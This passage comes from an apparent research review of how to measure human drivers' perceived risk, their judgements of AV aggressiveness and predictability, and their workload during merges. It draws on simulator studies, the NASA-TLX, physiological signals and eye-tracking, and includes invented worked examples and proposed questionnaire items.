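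Despite these problems, continuous ratings can agree closely with spoken ones. He and colleagues (2022) found a correlation of 0.983 between peak finger pressure and the spoken risk rating, after averaging both across participants. Averaging hides disagreement between an individual's two ratings, and the same people gave both ratings within moments of each other. Even so, the result suggests that people rating how dangerous an event was largely report its worst moment.

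### Are continuous ratings less repeatable?

*Development and Evaluation of Comfort Assessment Approaches for Passengers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Su, Brooks and Jia, 2023) compared button pressure with a seven-point scale on a phone as measures of discomfort. Ten people watched 27 short simulated rides twice each, imagining they were passengers. After each ride, they pressed the button with a force that matched their discomfort, then chose a number on the phone. Because people press with different strengths, the researchers used practice presses to convert each person's force to the seven-point range.

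Repeatability was the lower of a person's two ratings of the same ride divided by the higher, so identical ratings scored 1. The average was 0.82 for the phone and 0.74 for the button, and the phone scored higher for every participant. Merging the seven levels into three raised the averages to 0.92 for the phone and 0.87 for the button.

That improvement is partly automatic, because a scale with fewer levels can't register small disagreements. The ratio also penalizes a one-point change more at low ratings, so a change from 1 to 2 scores 0.5, while a change from 6 to 7 scores 0.86. But the phone's advantage is believable, since choosing the number 4 twice is easier than pressing twice with the same force.

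The study compared two ways of answering, both used after the video had ended, so it does not show that ratings made during a drive are less repeatable than ratings made afterwards. The researchers kept only the peak force of each button press, and the button would have been at a further disadvantage if participants had also needed to time their presses. For merges, a device with a few clear levels may be a good compromise. It would lose fine detail, but much of that detail may reflect variation in how hard the driver's thumb presses rather than in how safe the driver feels.

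### Estimating a time course from single ratings

Large numbers of people can rate short videos online without any special device. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, collected 141,628 online video ratings from 2,164 people. In the 105 scripted motorway events, another vehicle braked ahead, merged in front and then braked, or moved over from the next lane, or the viewer's own AV merged into traffic. They cut each video into six-second clips, and people rated the most dangerous moment of each clip from 0 to 10. The paper's 236 hours of interactions is the number of ratings multiplied by six seconds, so it counts a clip again each time someone rated it.

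A single rating gives the height of the worst moment but not how long the risk lasted. To estimate the rest, the researchers assumed that perceived risk rises quickly after an event and falls more slowly. They took the shape of this response from a simulator study in which 25 people had rated risk continuously, and placed one response at each scripted moment, such as the start of a lane change or of braking. In simplified form, if r(t) is perceived risk at time t:

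r(t) = baseline + w₁k₁(t − τ₁) + w₂k₂(t − τ₂) + …

rating of a clip ≈ highest value of r(t) during that clip

Here τ is the time of a scripted moment, and k and w are the shape and strength of the response to it. The script fixes the times and the simulator study limits the shapes. The method then searches for the strengths and baseline that best reproduce the ratings.

He and colleagues (2025) tested the method on nine simulator events that they had not used to set the response shapes. They kept only the highest rating from each six-second segment, plus the first and last values of the full recording, and reconstructed the rest. The typical error was 0.29 points on the ten-point scale, and the average rank correlation with the real recording was 0.72. The reconstruction works well for these events, but all nine involved a vehicle merging and then braking, and the other three types of event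 were not tested this way. The online ratings also lacked the known start and end values that helped in the test.

In another check, a neural network predicted the estimated curves from the vehicles' movements, with an average correlation of 0.81 for events not used in training. This is weaker support than it seems, because the method places rises in risk at scripted manoeuvres, which also appear in the movement data. The researchers had also removed sets of ratings that did not fit the group's pattern, so the remaining viewers probably look more alike than drivers are.

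The curves illustrate why peak risk alone is not enough. Two clips had similar peaks, 5.41 and 5.11, but their average risks were 5.41 and 2.78. The car followed another closely throughout the first clip, while in the second the vehicle ahead braked briefly. He et al. (2025) therefore add three summaries to the peak. Cumulative risk is the area under the curve, and mean risk is that area divided by the duration. A concentration index is close to 0 when the risk comes in a brief spike and close to 1 when it is spread evenly. The averages depend partly on the assumed response shapes, and the researchers warn against using the curves to determine exactly when a peak occurs within a clip.

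The viewers imagined being users of the AV. In three of the four types of event, they saw another vehicle brake or move in ahead, much as an HDV driver does when an AV merges. The need to separate brief alarm from prolonged unease should therefore apply to HDV drivers too, and the same method should work if researchers collect new response shapes from people who are driving. The viewers' ratings should not apply to HDV drivers, because the viewers felt no motion and could not brake, whereas an HDV driver has both more control and more to do. In the remaining type of event, the viewer's own AV merged, so the viewer saw the encounter from the merging AV rather than from the HDV.

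### Faces, skin and heartbeats

Cameras and body sensors would avoid the distraction of a rating device. Van Elburg and colleagues tested whether software that recognises facial emotions could detect when people felt unsafe. They analysed the run that caused the most discomfort, in which the car drove dynamically and a pedestrian crossed. Of the 24 people whose faces they could analyse, 15 looked neutral throughout. Eight of the other nine looked happy at some point, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, perhaps from relief. Fear was the least detected emotion, with 0.19% of the software's total confidence score.

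The software's limitations explain only part of the failure. It is known to mistake fear for sadness or surprise, and eye-tracking glasses and a high camera hid parts of some faces. But when the researchers compared the videos with the comfort ratings, they saw no obvious expressions that the software had missed. People reported feeling uncomfortable without showing it, so a neutral face is poor evidence that a driver felt safe. They knew they were in a simulator, though, and a real near miss might produce stronger expressions.

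Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands become more active, and people cannot easily control it. Van Elburg and colleagues trained a neural network to predict comfort ratings on a ten-point scale. Its average error on test data was 1.33 points using only the car's acceleration, 1.35 using both acceleration and skin conductance, and 1.66 using skin conductance alone. Their conclusion that skin conductance is a reliable indicator therefore overstates these results. However, the runs repeated the same few motions, which made it unusually easy to predict ratings from motion. Skin conductance may still help to explain why two people rate the same ride differently, since the car's motion is identical for both.

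Skin conductance is also difficult to record from a driver. Muscle contractions affect it, according to Rubagotti and colleagues, and a driver has to grip and turn a wheel. In the experiment by He and colleagues (2022), the readings fell outside the sensor's range for 23 of the 25 participants.

Heart rate rose after the events in that experiment, but no more reliably for dangerous events than for mild ones. In the simulator data that He and colleagues (2025) used, it also lagged estimated risk by about 2.5 seconds, so a short merge may be over before heart rate responds. Pupil size reacts faster and tracked risk better in group averages, especially in the most critical event. Within individuals, however, He and colleagues (2022) found almost no correlation between pupil widening and peak reported risk.

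All these signals measure arousal, which also increases when someone is excited, working hard or feeling sick. They are most useful alongside a rating. If a driver's skin conductance and heart rate jump while the pressure sensor reads zero, the driver may have forgotten to press, and the researcher has a reason to ask about that merge.

### Turning a trace into a score

Even with a perfect recording, researchers usually need to reduce it to one number to compare vehicles. Suppose a driver meets two AVs and reports once a second how safe they feel, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). AV A cuts in sharply and then speeds away. AV B leaves more room but stays close in front. These ratings are invented:

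| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV A | 9 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| AV B | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Which AV made the driver feel safer depends on the summary:

| Summary | AV A | AV B | Safer AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final value | 9 | 5 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 4 | B |
| Time below 5 | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | A |
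| Time below 4 | 2 seconds | 0 seconds | B |

The final value mostly shows whether the driver has recovered, and it depends on when the recording stops. If it had stopped at second 4, AV B would have been rated higher, 5 to 2. If the driver's reports had also lagged by one second, the recording for AV A would have ended at a rating of 8 and missed the alarm. Researchers should therefore keep recording for several seconds after the merge.

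The minimum measures alarm well but doesn't distinguish a brief fright from a long one. Time below a threshold measures how long the unease lasted, but moving the threshold by one point reverses the result here, so a researcher who chose it after seeing the data could make either AV look better. One solution is to define the threshold in advance in terms the driver understands, such as the level at which they would want to move away from the other car.

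The result also depends on whether researchers summarise each driver's ratings before or after averaging across drivers. Suppose one driver's rating drops to 2 at second 4 and another's drops to 2 at second 6, and both report 8 at all other times. Each driver's minimum is 2, but the average of their ratings never falls below 5. Van Elburg and colleagues saw this kind of smoothing in their comfort ratings and compared each person's minimum instead.

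## Rating another vehicle as aggressive or predictable

Perceived safety describes the driver's state, so a low score shows that something went wrong in an encounter but not what the other car did. To find that out, researchers ask drivers to rate the other vehicle, often on how aggressive or predictable it was. Engineers can act on these ratings only if they know what drivers mean by these words.

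A driver might call a car aggressive because it seemed to be forcing them to give way, broke a rule of the road, moved abruptly, or just went first. These complaints need different remedies, since smoother acceleration won't help if the car keeps going when it's someone else's turn.

Even a slow car can seem aggressive. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues had drivers meet three kinds of AV at intersections. One participant called the slow, yielding AV "pushy aggressive", saying it reminded them of people who inch forward at a constant low speed and expect others to hurry up. This driver was judging the car's apparent intent, since its movements were neither fast nor sudden.

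Whether a car seems to break a rule depends on which rules the observing driver has in mind. Yang and colleagues asked their 50 participants, all from New York City, how they decide whether to yield. Of these, 46 mentioned order of arrival and 36 mentioned the other car's turning direction. Only four mentioned the official rule that the driver on the left yields when two cars arrive together at right angles. Many thought instead that a car going straight has priority over one turning left, whichever side it comes from. An AV that followed the official rule could therefore seem to these drivers to be breaking a rule.

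In the intersection experiment by Streubel and colleagues, the simulated cars had no turn signals. Drivers rated the naturalness of the AV's behaviour at 7.3 out of 10 on average, but as low as 5.9 when an oncoming AV turned left across their path. The researchers attributed this low rating to the missing signals. Drivers also rated the risk higher when the AV went first, so part of a bad rating may reflect having to wait.

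### Legibility and predictability

In everyday speech, a car is predictable if people can guess its next move. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) splits this idea into two properties. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects.

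They model legibility with Bayes' rule, in which the observer compares how well each possible goal explains the motion so far:

P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(motion so far | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a car on a ramp is equally likely to merge ahead of a driver or behind. In this invented example, cars hold a steady speed at first in 60% of merges of either kind, so a steady speed leaves the probability of a merge behind at 50%. Cars brake early in 5% of merges ahead and 20% of merges behind, so early braking raises that probability to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80%. Early braking is therefore more legible than a steady speed, but it is less predictable, because even a driver who knew the car would merge behind would expect it to hold its speed at first.

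Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test the two properties separately, using videos of a dot, a robot arm or a human arm moving towards one of two objects. To measure predictability, they told people the goal, had them draw the path they expected, and then asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how well the real path matched it. To measure legibility, they had other people stop the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a correct guess scored more the earlier it came.

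The direct path scored 0.8 points higher on average for matching expectations. A path that curved away from the other object scored higher for legibility, at 6.75 against 5.73. Both effects were small, and people did not find the robot arm's direct path more predictable than its curved one. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach, each described a different path. Drivers with little experience of AVs may likewise have no shared expectation for an AV to match.

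Exaggerating a movement to make it clearer can also confuse viewers. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who saw the most exaggerated path were more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object than those who saw a moderately exaggerated one. Similarly, an AV that braked very early to show it would merge behind another vehicle might look as if it were breaking down.

In *Increasing Perceived Value Between Human and Robots*, Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and colleagues developed a test that covers both properties with one set of clips. Sixteen people watched 12 simulated clips of a robot carrying a folder to one of three tables while a person crossed its path. The researchers paused each clip just before the two met. Participants predicted which table the robot was heading for and whether it would change direction, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then watched the whole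 clip, said whether the robot had behaved as expected and, if it had not, rated how surprising its behaviour was.

The researchers call all of this legibility, but by Dragan and Srinivasa's definitions the prediction measures legibility and the later questions are closer to predictability. Across four navigation programs, people predicted the right table in 67% to 83% of clips, with no significant differences, and average confidence was similar for all four. But one program behaved as expected in only 15% of clips, compared with 58% to 65% for the others. That program planned its route around people but did not account for them when choosing each movement. With that program, people could usually tell where the robot was going but not how it would get there. Three clips showed the robot hitting the person, which probably lowered some of these figures, but at least one of those clips came from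 a program that behaved as expected much more often.

For a merge, researchers would have to change the prediction question. The lane is about to end, so everyone knows where the car is going but not who will go first. Drivers can't answer questions mid-merge, so researchers could show recordings from the driver's seat to people who don't know the outcome, pause them a second or two before the cars meet, and ask which car will go first.

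With only two possible answers, people would be right half the time by guessing, so each viewer would need to judge several merges. Researchers should also score confidence together with accuracy, since a driver who is certain and wrong is in more danger than one who is unsure. The test is weaker when the AV is interaction-aware, because who goes first depends partly on how the driver responds, and a viewer can't respond. A viewer may correctly predict what would have happened if they had been driving and still be marked wrong.

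### Aggressiveness scores computed from motion

Engineers often calculate aggressiveness from a vehicle's movements instead of asking people to rate it. *Brain-Inspired Modelling and Decision-making for Human-Like Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment* (2022) gives a car a higher score the faster it goes and the higher its yaw rate, which is how quickly it turns. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) uses acceleration and time headway, and treats a car that follows closely as more aggressive. A car tailgating in slow traffic would look aggressive by its headway but not by its speed or yaw rate.

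Both methods start from assumptions about what aggressive driving looks like. Cheung, Bera and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Driver Behaviors using Trajectory Features for Vehicle Navigation*, started from people's ratings. They rendered recorded traffic from a California freeway as video, highlighted one car in red, and asked 100 people how far they agreed that it was aggressive, reckless, threatening, careful, cautious or timid. They then looked for the features of the car's motion that best predicted each seven-point rating. For aggressiveness, with every feature scaled to a similar range, the result was:

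aggressive = 4.04 × relative speed + 1.63 × weaving + 0.88 × sideways jerk − 0.82 × average speed − 0.46 × gap ahead − 2.58

Relative speed here measures how much faster the car is going than its neighbours, with nearby neighbours counting for more, and it has by far the largest weight. Average speed has a negative weight, so if two cars are alike in every other feature, the faster one gets a slightly lower predicted rating. A score that always rises with speed would conflict with this result. People seem to object more to a car that rushes past others than to one that is simply going fast.

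The distance to the car in front has the smallest weight, which counts against scores based on following distance. *MAVERIC* (2023), which adjusts how aggressively an automated car drives for its own user, similarly found no significant correlation between the minimum distance to the car ahead and the aggressive direction in its learned map of driving styles. Following distance could still matter a lot to a driver with another car close behind, but neither result tests this directly.

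The exact weights may be unreliable because average speed and relative speed overlap, and the weights of overlapping features can shift or even change sign. Cheung and colleagues report that predictions for cars left out of the fitting were off by less than one point on average, but if most cars received middling ratings, predicting the average every time might do almost as well. The viewers also watched from a virtual camera that followed the highlighted car, and they never had to brake for it.

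The weight of sideways jerk, a measure of abrupt sideways movement, varies with the adjective, from 0.88 for "aggressive" to −0.10 for "reckless" and −0.28 for "threatening". Even so, a single underlying dimension accounted for 73% of the variation in the six ratings, with the three hostile words at one end and the three careful ones at the other, so researchers would gain little from asking about all six. None of the words was "predictable", so we can't tell from this result whether predictability belongs on the same dimension.

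In the simulator study by Streubel and colleagues, drivers rated the AV's aggressive setting, which accepted smaller time margins, as riskier than the passive one in all six traffic scenarios. When the AV turned left across their path from the opposite direction, for example, the average risk rating was 4.3 out of 10 for the aggressive setting and 2.5 for the passive one. The engineers' labels therefore agreed with the drivers' average risk ratings, although the drivers did not rate aggressiveness itself. The measured time gap only weakly predicted individual ratings.

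*Perceived safety and predictability of human/AV interactions* (Figalova, He and colleagues, 2023) similarly says that computed safety measures such as minimum TTC can work well for actual road safety, but that whether they capture perceived safety "remains largely unknown". Until researchers have checked a computed score against drivers' ratings in the same kind of encounter, it would be clearer to name the score after what it measures, such as short headway or hard acceleration.

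### An AV that never yields, always yields or responds

The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how an AV can seem aggressive without confusing anyone. Of the 56 people who began, 50 finished and six stopped because of motion sickness. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset, drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and met an AV in 12 trials, one for each combination of four intersection types and three AVs. Both cars faced yield signs. The AV matched the participant's speed on the approach so that the two cars would arrive at about the same time.

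The three AVs looked identical but behaved differently. One never yielded and drove straight through. Another was meant to always yield, so it slowed down, crept forward at a constant speed to the edge of the intersection and then crossed. The third responded to the driver, using a neural network trained on recorded encounters between pairs of human drivers to decide when to go.

After each trial, participants rated from 0 to 10 how familiar the other car's behaviour was from real traffic. The averages were 8.27 for the responsive AV, 7.41 for the never-yield AV and 7.30 for the always-yield AV. The responsive AV's lead was statistically significant but small, since the type of AV explained 3.6% of the variation in the ratings.

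Participants also rated their hesitance, relaxation and stress on five-point scales. The last column gives the effect size as partial eta squared, the proportion of variation that the type of AV explains after excluding variation explained by the other factors.

| Rating | Responsive compared with never-yield | Responsive compared with always-yield | Never-yield compared with always-yield | Effect size |
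|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitance | No significant difference (0.02) | 0.39 lower | 0.41 lower | 0.025 |
| Relaxation | 0.90 higher | 0.55 higher | 0.35 lower | 0.180 |
| Stress | 0.78 lower | 0.49 lower | 0.29 higher | 0.151 |

The type of AV affected relaxation and stress much more than hesitance. Its effect on hesitance depended on the type of intersection and who had the right of way, while its effects on relaxation and stress were fairly consistent.

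The never-yield AV was the most stressful, and 20 participants called it aggressive and 15 called it "reckless". Yet it caused no more hesitance than the responsive AV. One driver said its firm decision to go made it easy to know they should yield, so the encounter took little mental effort. The always-yield AV was less stressful but left people unsure what to do. One participant didn't know whether to go and waited until the AV went.

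Aggressiveness and unpredictability therefore need separate scales. On a single scale from bad to good driving, these two AVs could get the same low score for opposite reasons, and an engineer who then made both more cautious would make the always-yield AV worse. The evidence for separating the scales is indirect. Participants did not rate aggressiveness or predictability, their comments were voluntary, and hesitance describes the driver rather than the AV.

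Yang and colleagues credit much of the responsive AV's success to its familiarity, but some of their data cast doubt on this. One participant reached the intersection first, but the never-yield AV went anyway. The participant was very hesitant, very unrelaxed and very stressed, yet gave the AV 10 out of 10 for familiarity because it was just like the inconsiderate drivers they knew. The never-yield and always-yield AVs were also almost equally familiar on average, but drivers were clearly more relaxed with the always-yield one. Drivers may have liked the responsive AV because it reacted to them rather than because it seemed familiar. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the responsive AV was also the most familiar.

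### Did drivers just like going first?

A simpler explanation would be that people prefer whichever car lets them go first. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, used data from the same experiment and counted which car crossed first at each type of intersection. They do not give overall totals, but adding up their counts produces these figures:

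| AV | Trials in which the AV went first | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never-yield | 185 of 195 | 95% |
| Responsive | 84 of 200 | 42% |
| Always-yield | 48 of 199 | 24% |

Drivers were more relaxed and less stressed with the responsive AV than with the always-yield AV, even though the responsive AV went ahead of them much more often. This suggests that they cared about more than going first. The always-yield AV still went first in about a quarter of trials, which fits the comments from people who waited for it until it crossed.

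The same counts suggest that the responsive AV was better at taking turns. At intersections with a clear right of way, it went first in 41 of 75 trials (55%) when it had the right of way and in 23 of 75 (31%) when the driver did. The never-yield AV went first in about 95% of trials either way. These totals do not rule out the possibility that going first affected individual ratings. Testing that would require matching each rating with the outcome of its trial.

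Broaddus and colleagues also studied how drivers used the pedals. They fitted a response map, an equation that predicts a driver's acceleration or braking from the positions of both cars over the previous three seconds, with a half-second delay for reaction time. At one intersection, the driver had the right of way but the AV went first. The equation predicted that drivers would brake when close to the responsive and always-yield AVs, but accelerate with the never-yield AV because it cleared the intersection so quickly. This fits the never-yield AV's low hesitance ratings, although it is only one of a few examples they examine closely. It also shows that braking is a poor measure of how aggressive a car seems, since drivers may not need to brake for a car they strongly dislike.

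### Limits of the intersection ratings

Yang and colleagues analysed only the 544 of 600 trials in which participants said they had noticed the other car. Participants did not notice the always-yield AV in 26 trials, the never-yield AV in 18 and the responsive AV in 12. If drivers tend to overlook cars that stay out of their way, excluding these trials removed some of the always-yield AV's easiest encounters and made it look worse than it was. On a real road, a merge that the other driver barely notices may be a very good one. Researchers should report unnoticed encounters for each AV rather than drop them.

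The researchers wrote the four questions for this study, one for each quality, so there is little evidence of how reliable the answers are. Relaxation and stress are also close to opposites, so the responsive AV's better ratings on both are weaker support than two independent results would be.

Some of the wording could be clearer too. The hesitance question uses the phrase "course of action in the interaction space", which most people wouldn't use when talking about an intersection. The familiarity question gives the scale as 1 to 10 but then explains what 0 means. The slider ran from 0 to 10, so this mistake probably had little effect.

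The researchers also told participants after the practice drive that they would meet AVs. One participant compared the always-yield AV to stand-offs with Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, which they said had lasted up to 30 seconds. A driver might interpret a pause as politeness if they think a person is driving, but as confusion if they think the car is automated. Streubel and colleagues did not tell their drivers that the other car was automated, but the two studies differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how this knowledge affects ratings.

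Scarì and colleagues describe two kinds of deception that can help isolate this effect. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person drives a car that looks automated. In the reverse, participants believe a person is driving a simulated car that a program controls. Researchers can use either method to change what people believe about a car while keeping its movements much the same, but participants don't encounter the behaviour of a real AV.

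Li (2025), in *Designing Communication for Automated Vehicles in Urban Traffic*, examines drivers' preconceptions about AVs at a bottleneck, where a narrow road makes two approaching drivers work out who goes first. Drivers separately rated how safe the situation felt, how well they understood the approaching vehicle's behaviour and how much they trusted the vehicle. Separate ratings are useful because the word "automated" might change how much drivers trust a car without changing how well they understand its behaviour.

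Local driving habits also limit how widely the results apply. When participants reacted strongly against the never-yield AV, the researchers asked whether its behaviour felt familiar, and all but two said it did because they expected such driving in New York. Drivers in a calmer city might find the same AV stranger and more alarming. Yang and colleagues expect their responsive AV to do less well in places with different driving customs.

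### Example questions for a merge

A good question names the manoeuvre, asks about one quality and doesn't hint at the answer. It should refer to "the other car" unless the study has told all the drivers that the car is automated. Researchers can first let drivers describe the merge in their own words, as in the Delft experiment, then ask about aggressiveness, and then ask about possible reasons for it. Asking first whose turn it was might remind drivers of a grievance and change their rating of aggressiveness.

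The questions below apply these lessons to a driver on the highway. Researchers would still need to check the questions' reliability and validity in a pilot study.

| Quality | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | When did you first notice the other car? | Before it began to merge / While it was merging / Afterwards / Not at all |
| Aggressiveness | How aggressively did the other car merge? | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) |
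| Apparent intent | How much did the other car seem to be pushing you to give way? | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) |
| Abruptness | How sudden were the other car's movements? | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) |
| Road customs | Whose turn was it to go first? | Mine / The other car's / Unclear |
| Predictability | Once you knew which car would go first, how closely did the other car's movements match what you expected? | 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely) |
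| Legibility, asked of new viewers during a paused recording | Which car will go first? | The car I am watching from / The other car |
| Confidence, asked straight after the legibility question | How sure are you? | 1 (just guessing) to 7 (certain) |

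## Measuring the workload of the other driver

The always-yield AV in the New York experiment made drivers work out whether to go, although it was not especially stressful. The effort of deciding is part of their workload, and a rating of aggressiveness can miss it.

Scarì and colleagues warn that AVs could reduce their users' workload at the expense of other road users. During a merge, an AV's passenger can read because software does the driving, but the HDV driver alongside still has to watch the AV, guess what it will do and adjust to it. This takes more effort if the AV's behaviour is confusing.

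Researchers don't agree on what workload is. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. Some concern the demands of the task, others the person's effort, and others the person's performance. Two drivers can face the same demand from a merging AV and end up with the same gap, although one eased off early and the other struggled throughout. Effort is usually the most relevant of the three for measuring the effect on the other driver.

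### Calculating a NASA-TLX score

The most common workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA developed mainly for aviation. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland based it on ratings from 16 experiments, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation.

A participant first rates six subscales, each on a line with 20 intervals that converts to a score from 0 to 100. The participant then sees all 15 possible pairs of subscales and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A subscale's weight is the number of times the participant chose it, from 0 to 5, so the weights add up to 15.

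weighted score = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

raw score = sum of ratings / 6

The raw score leaves out the pairwise choices. In the invented example below, a driver rates merges with two AVs. AV A hesitated and then rushed in. AV B's plan was clear, but the driver had to brake and steer to make room. NASA's manual allows one set of weights for different versions of the same task, so the driver makes the pairwise choices only once.

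| Subscale | What it asks | Weight | AV A | AV B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding and looking did it take? | 4 | 70 | 50 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity did it take? | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel? | 5 | 80 | 50 |
| Performance | How successful were you? (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 1 | 30 | 50 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work to perform at that level? | 2 | 55 | 60 |
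| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed did you feel? | 3 | 45 | 30 |

For AV A, the weighted score is (280 + 0 + 400 + 30 + 110 + 135) / 15, or 63.7, compared with 47.3 for AV B. The raw score is 50 for both, so the difference comes entirely from the weights.

Performance is the only subscale that runs from good to poor, and the manual warns that this has confused some people. A driver who marks 90 to mean "I did very well" mistakenly raises their workload score.

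### Are the weights worth collecting?

*Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) describes some odd consequences of the pairwise choices. Participants can't say that two subscales matter equally. If their choices are consistent, the weights must be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, however much or little the subscales differ in importance. The top subscale then counts for a third of the score and the bottom one for nothing. In the example, if the driver had wrenched the wheel to avoid AV B and rated physical demand at 100, the weighted score would still be 47.3, but the raw score would rise to 56.7.

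Virtanen and colleagues consider the raw score justified only when researchers already know that the six subscales matter about equally. They recommend other ways to set the weights. In the simplest, called Swing, the participant gives the most important subscale 100 points and the others anything from 0 to 100, with ties allowed. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) defends the full procedure on the grounds that raw and weighted averages can differ greatly in specific cases.

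*NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which compared the raw and weighted scores. The raw score was sometimes more sensitive, sometimes less and sometimes the same, "so it seems you can take your pick". For comparing AVs, the raw score reported with all six ratings is probably enough. In the example, the separate ratings show that the workload AV A caused was mostly mental demand and time pressure, which neither overall score reveals.

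Researchers who do collect weights should ask for them after some practice merges but before the ratings. According to the manual, weights given before any exposure to the task provide little information about it. Virtanen and colleagues worry that the ratings will influence any weights given afterwards.

### Criticism of the scale

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, object to averaging the six subscales. An average treats the step from 20 to 30 as equal to the step from 70 to 80, and ten points of frustration as equal to ten points of time pressure. But a driver marking a line may only mean that one merge was worse than another. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by checking each subscale separately. If most drivers rate AV A worse than AV B on all six, the conclusion that A is worse doesn't depend on averaging.

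According to the HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the scale's developers reported a test of validity but no measure of reliability and no test of whether the six subscales measure separate things. Users have complained that the subscales often correlate. Hart replies that this shows they all measure some aspect of the same underlying thing. That is a fair defence of the overall score, but it weakens the case for reading much into small differences between subscales.

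Babaei and colleagues go further and question whether the scale measures workload. They had people do a typical computer task and fill in both NASA-TLX and a newer workload questionnaire. Two measures of the same thing should agree, but the researchers found little evidence that these did, or that either was sensitive to differences that matter to designers. The result comes from computer use, so it doesn't show that the scale fails for driving. In her survey, Hart found the scale reasonably sensitive across many settings, but she concedes that when a study finds no difference in ratings, it is almost impossible to tell whether the scale missed a difference or there was none.

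Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019), in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, discuss two ways to interpret workload measures that disagree. If workload is a real state of the driver, ratings, pupil size and heart rate should all reflect it, and disagreement means that at least one measure is wrong. Alternatively, workload may be just a convenient name for what each instrument records, and the test is whether those recordings predict anything useful. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* leans towards the second view. On that view, a study that measured gaze and a study that used NASA-TLX measured different things, even if both results are reported as workload.

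Taylor's *Tipping the Scales* examines how smaller choices, such as the design of the rating lines, rounding and reversed scales, affect the scores, which is another reason not to compare scores from different laboratories. There is also no accepted "redline", a score above which workload is too high, so a score of 60 after merging with an AV means little alone. Researchers need to compare it with scores from the same drivers merging with human-driven cars.

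### Secondary tasks, pupils and heart rate

Drivers fill in a questionnaire after the event, but other methods can measure workload while they drive. In a secondary task, the driver does something simple while driving, such as pressing a button at each tone. Slow or missed responses suggest that driving leaves little spare capacity.

The measured workload depends on which second task the researcher picks. Babaei and colleagues describe the theory that people have several separate pools of attention, which is why listening to directions while driving is easier than reading them. A task that uses tones may therefore underestimate the load from a merge, which is mostly visual. A visual task would compete more directly, but it would also take the driver's eyes off the merging car. Drivers may also stop answering when a merge gets difficult. Counting missed tones would capture this, while averaging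 only the responses received would be misleading.

Pupils widen with mental effort, and Scarì and colleagues consider pupil size a less biased measure than questionnaires. But pupils also shrink in bright light, so if a white truck fills the view in a headset, a driver's pupils may shrink just as the driver starts working harder. Researchers need to record the brightness of the scene and correct for it.

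Heart rate is too slow a measure of workload for most merges, as the simulator data on perceived risk suggested. At 80 beats per minute, the heart beats fewer than seven times in five seconds.

| Measure | What changes it besides workload | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Secondary task | Practice, the sense it uses, a decision to ignore it | One reading per tone, so perhaps one or two in a merge |
| Pupil size | Light, fear, excitement | About a second |
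| Heart rate | Physical effort, stress, getting used to the experiment | Several seconds or longer |
| Gaze | Caution, curiosity, how visible the other car is | Under a second for one glance, but a whole encounter for total looking time |

### What a long look means

Eye-tracking is convenient because it doesn't interrupt the driver and many virtual-reality headsets have it built in. Scarì and colleagues assumed that drivers look at another vehicle more often and for longer as their workload rises. In their merging experiment, drivers spent longer looking at the AV than at a human-driven car.

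High workload is one explanation for a longer look. A driver may also be cautious, curious or unable to see the other car easily. Each explanation predicts something else that researchers could measure:

| Reason for looking longer | Extra measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| High workload | A secondary task with tones | Responses become slower or stop while the driver watches the car |
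| Caution | Time headway, and when the driver lifts off the accelerator | The driver slows earlier or leaves more room, with little change in the secondary task |
| Curiosity | Looks at the same car when it passes without merging, over several meetings | The driver looks just as long without a conflict, and less after a few meetings |
| Hard-to-see position | The angle to the car and how much of it is visible from the driver's seat | The difference disappears when the cars are in the same relative positions |

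Caution and workload can overlap as explanations, since being cautious takes effort. If researchers can add only one measure, a secondary task is the most useful because it tests the workload explanation directly.

Adjusting for the AV's position needs particular care in a merge. The Delft simulator had no mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads to check a car beside them. If an AV tends to stay level with the driver's shoulder, the driver will have to look for longer, and adjusting for position would remove that difference. But that position results from how the AV drives, and the extra head-turning is still work for the driver. Researchers should report the result both with and without the adjustment. The adjusted figure shows whether the AV was harder to understand, while the unadjusted one also includes the effort of finding it.

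Total looking time also grows with the length of the encounter. A driver who watches the other car for two seconds of a five-second merge and three seconds of a 7.5-second merge has watched it for 40% of the time in both. And a short look doesn't prove the merge was easy, because a driver busy steering may have no time to look at the other car.
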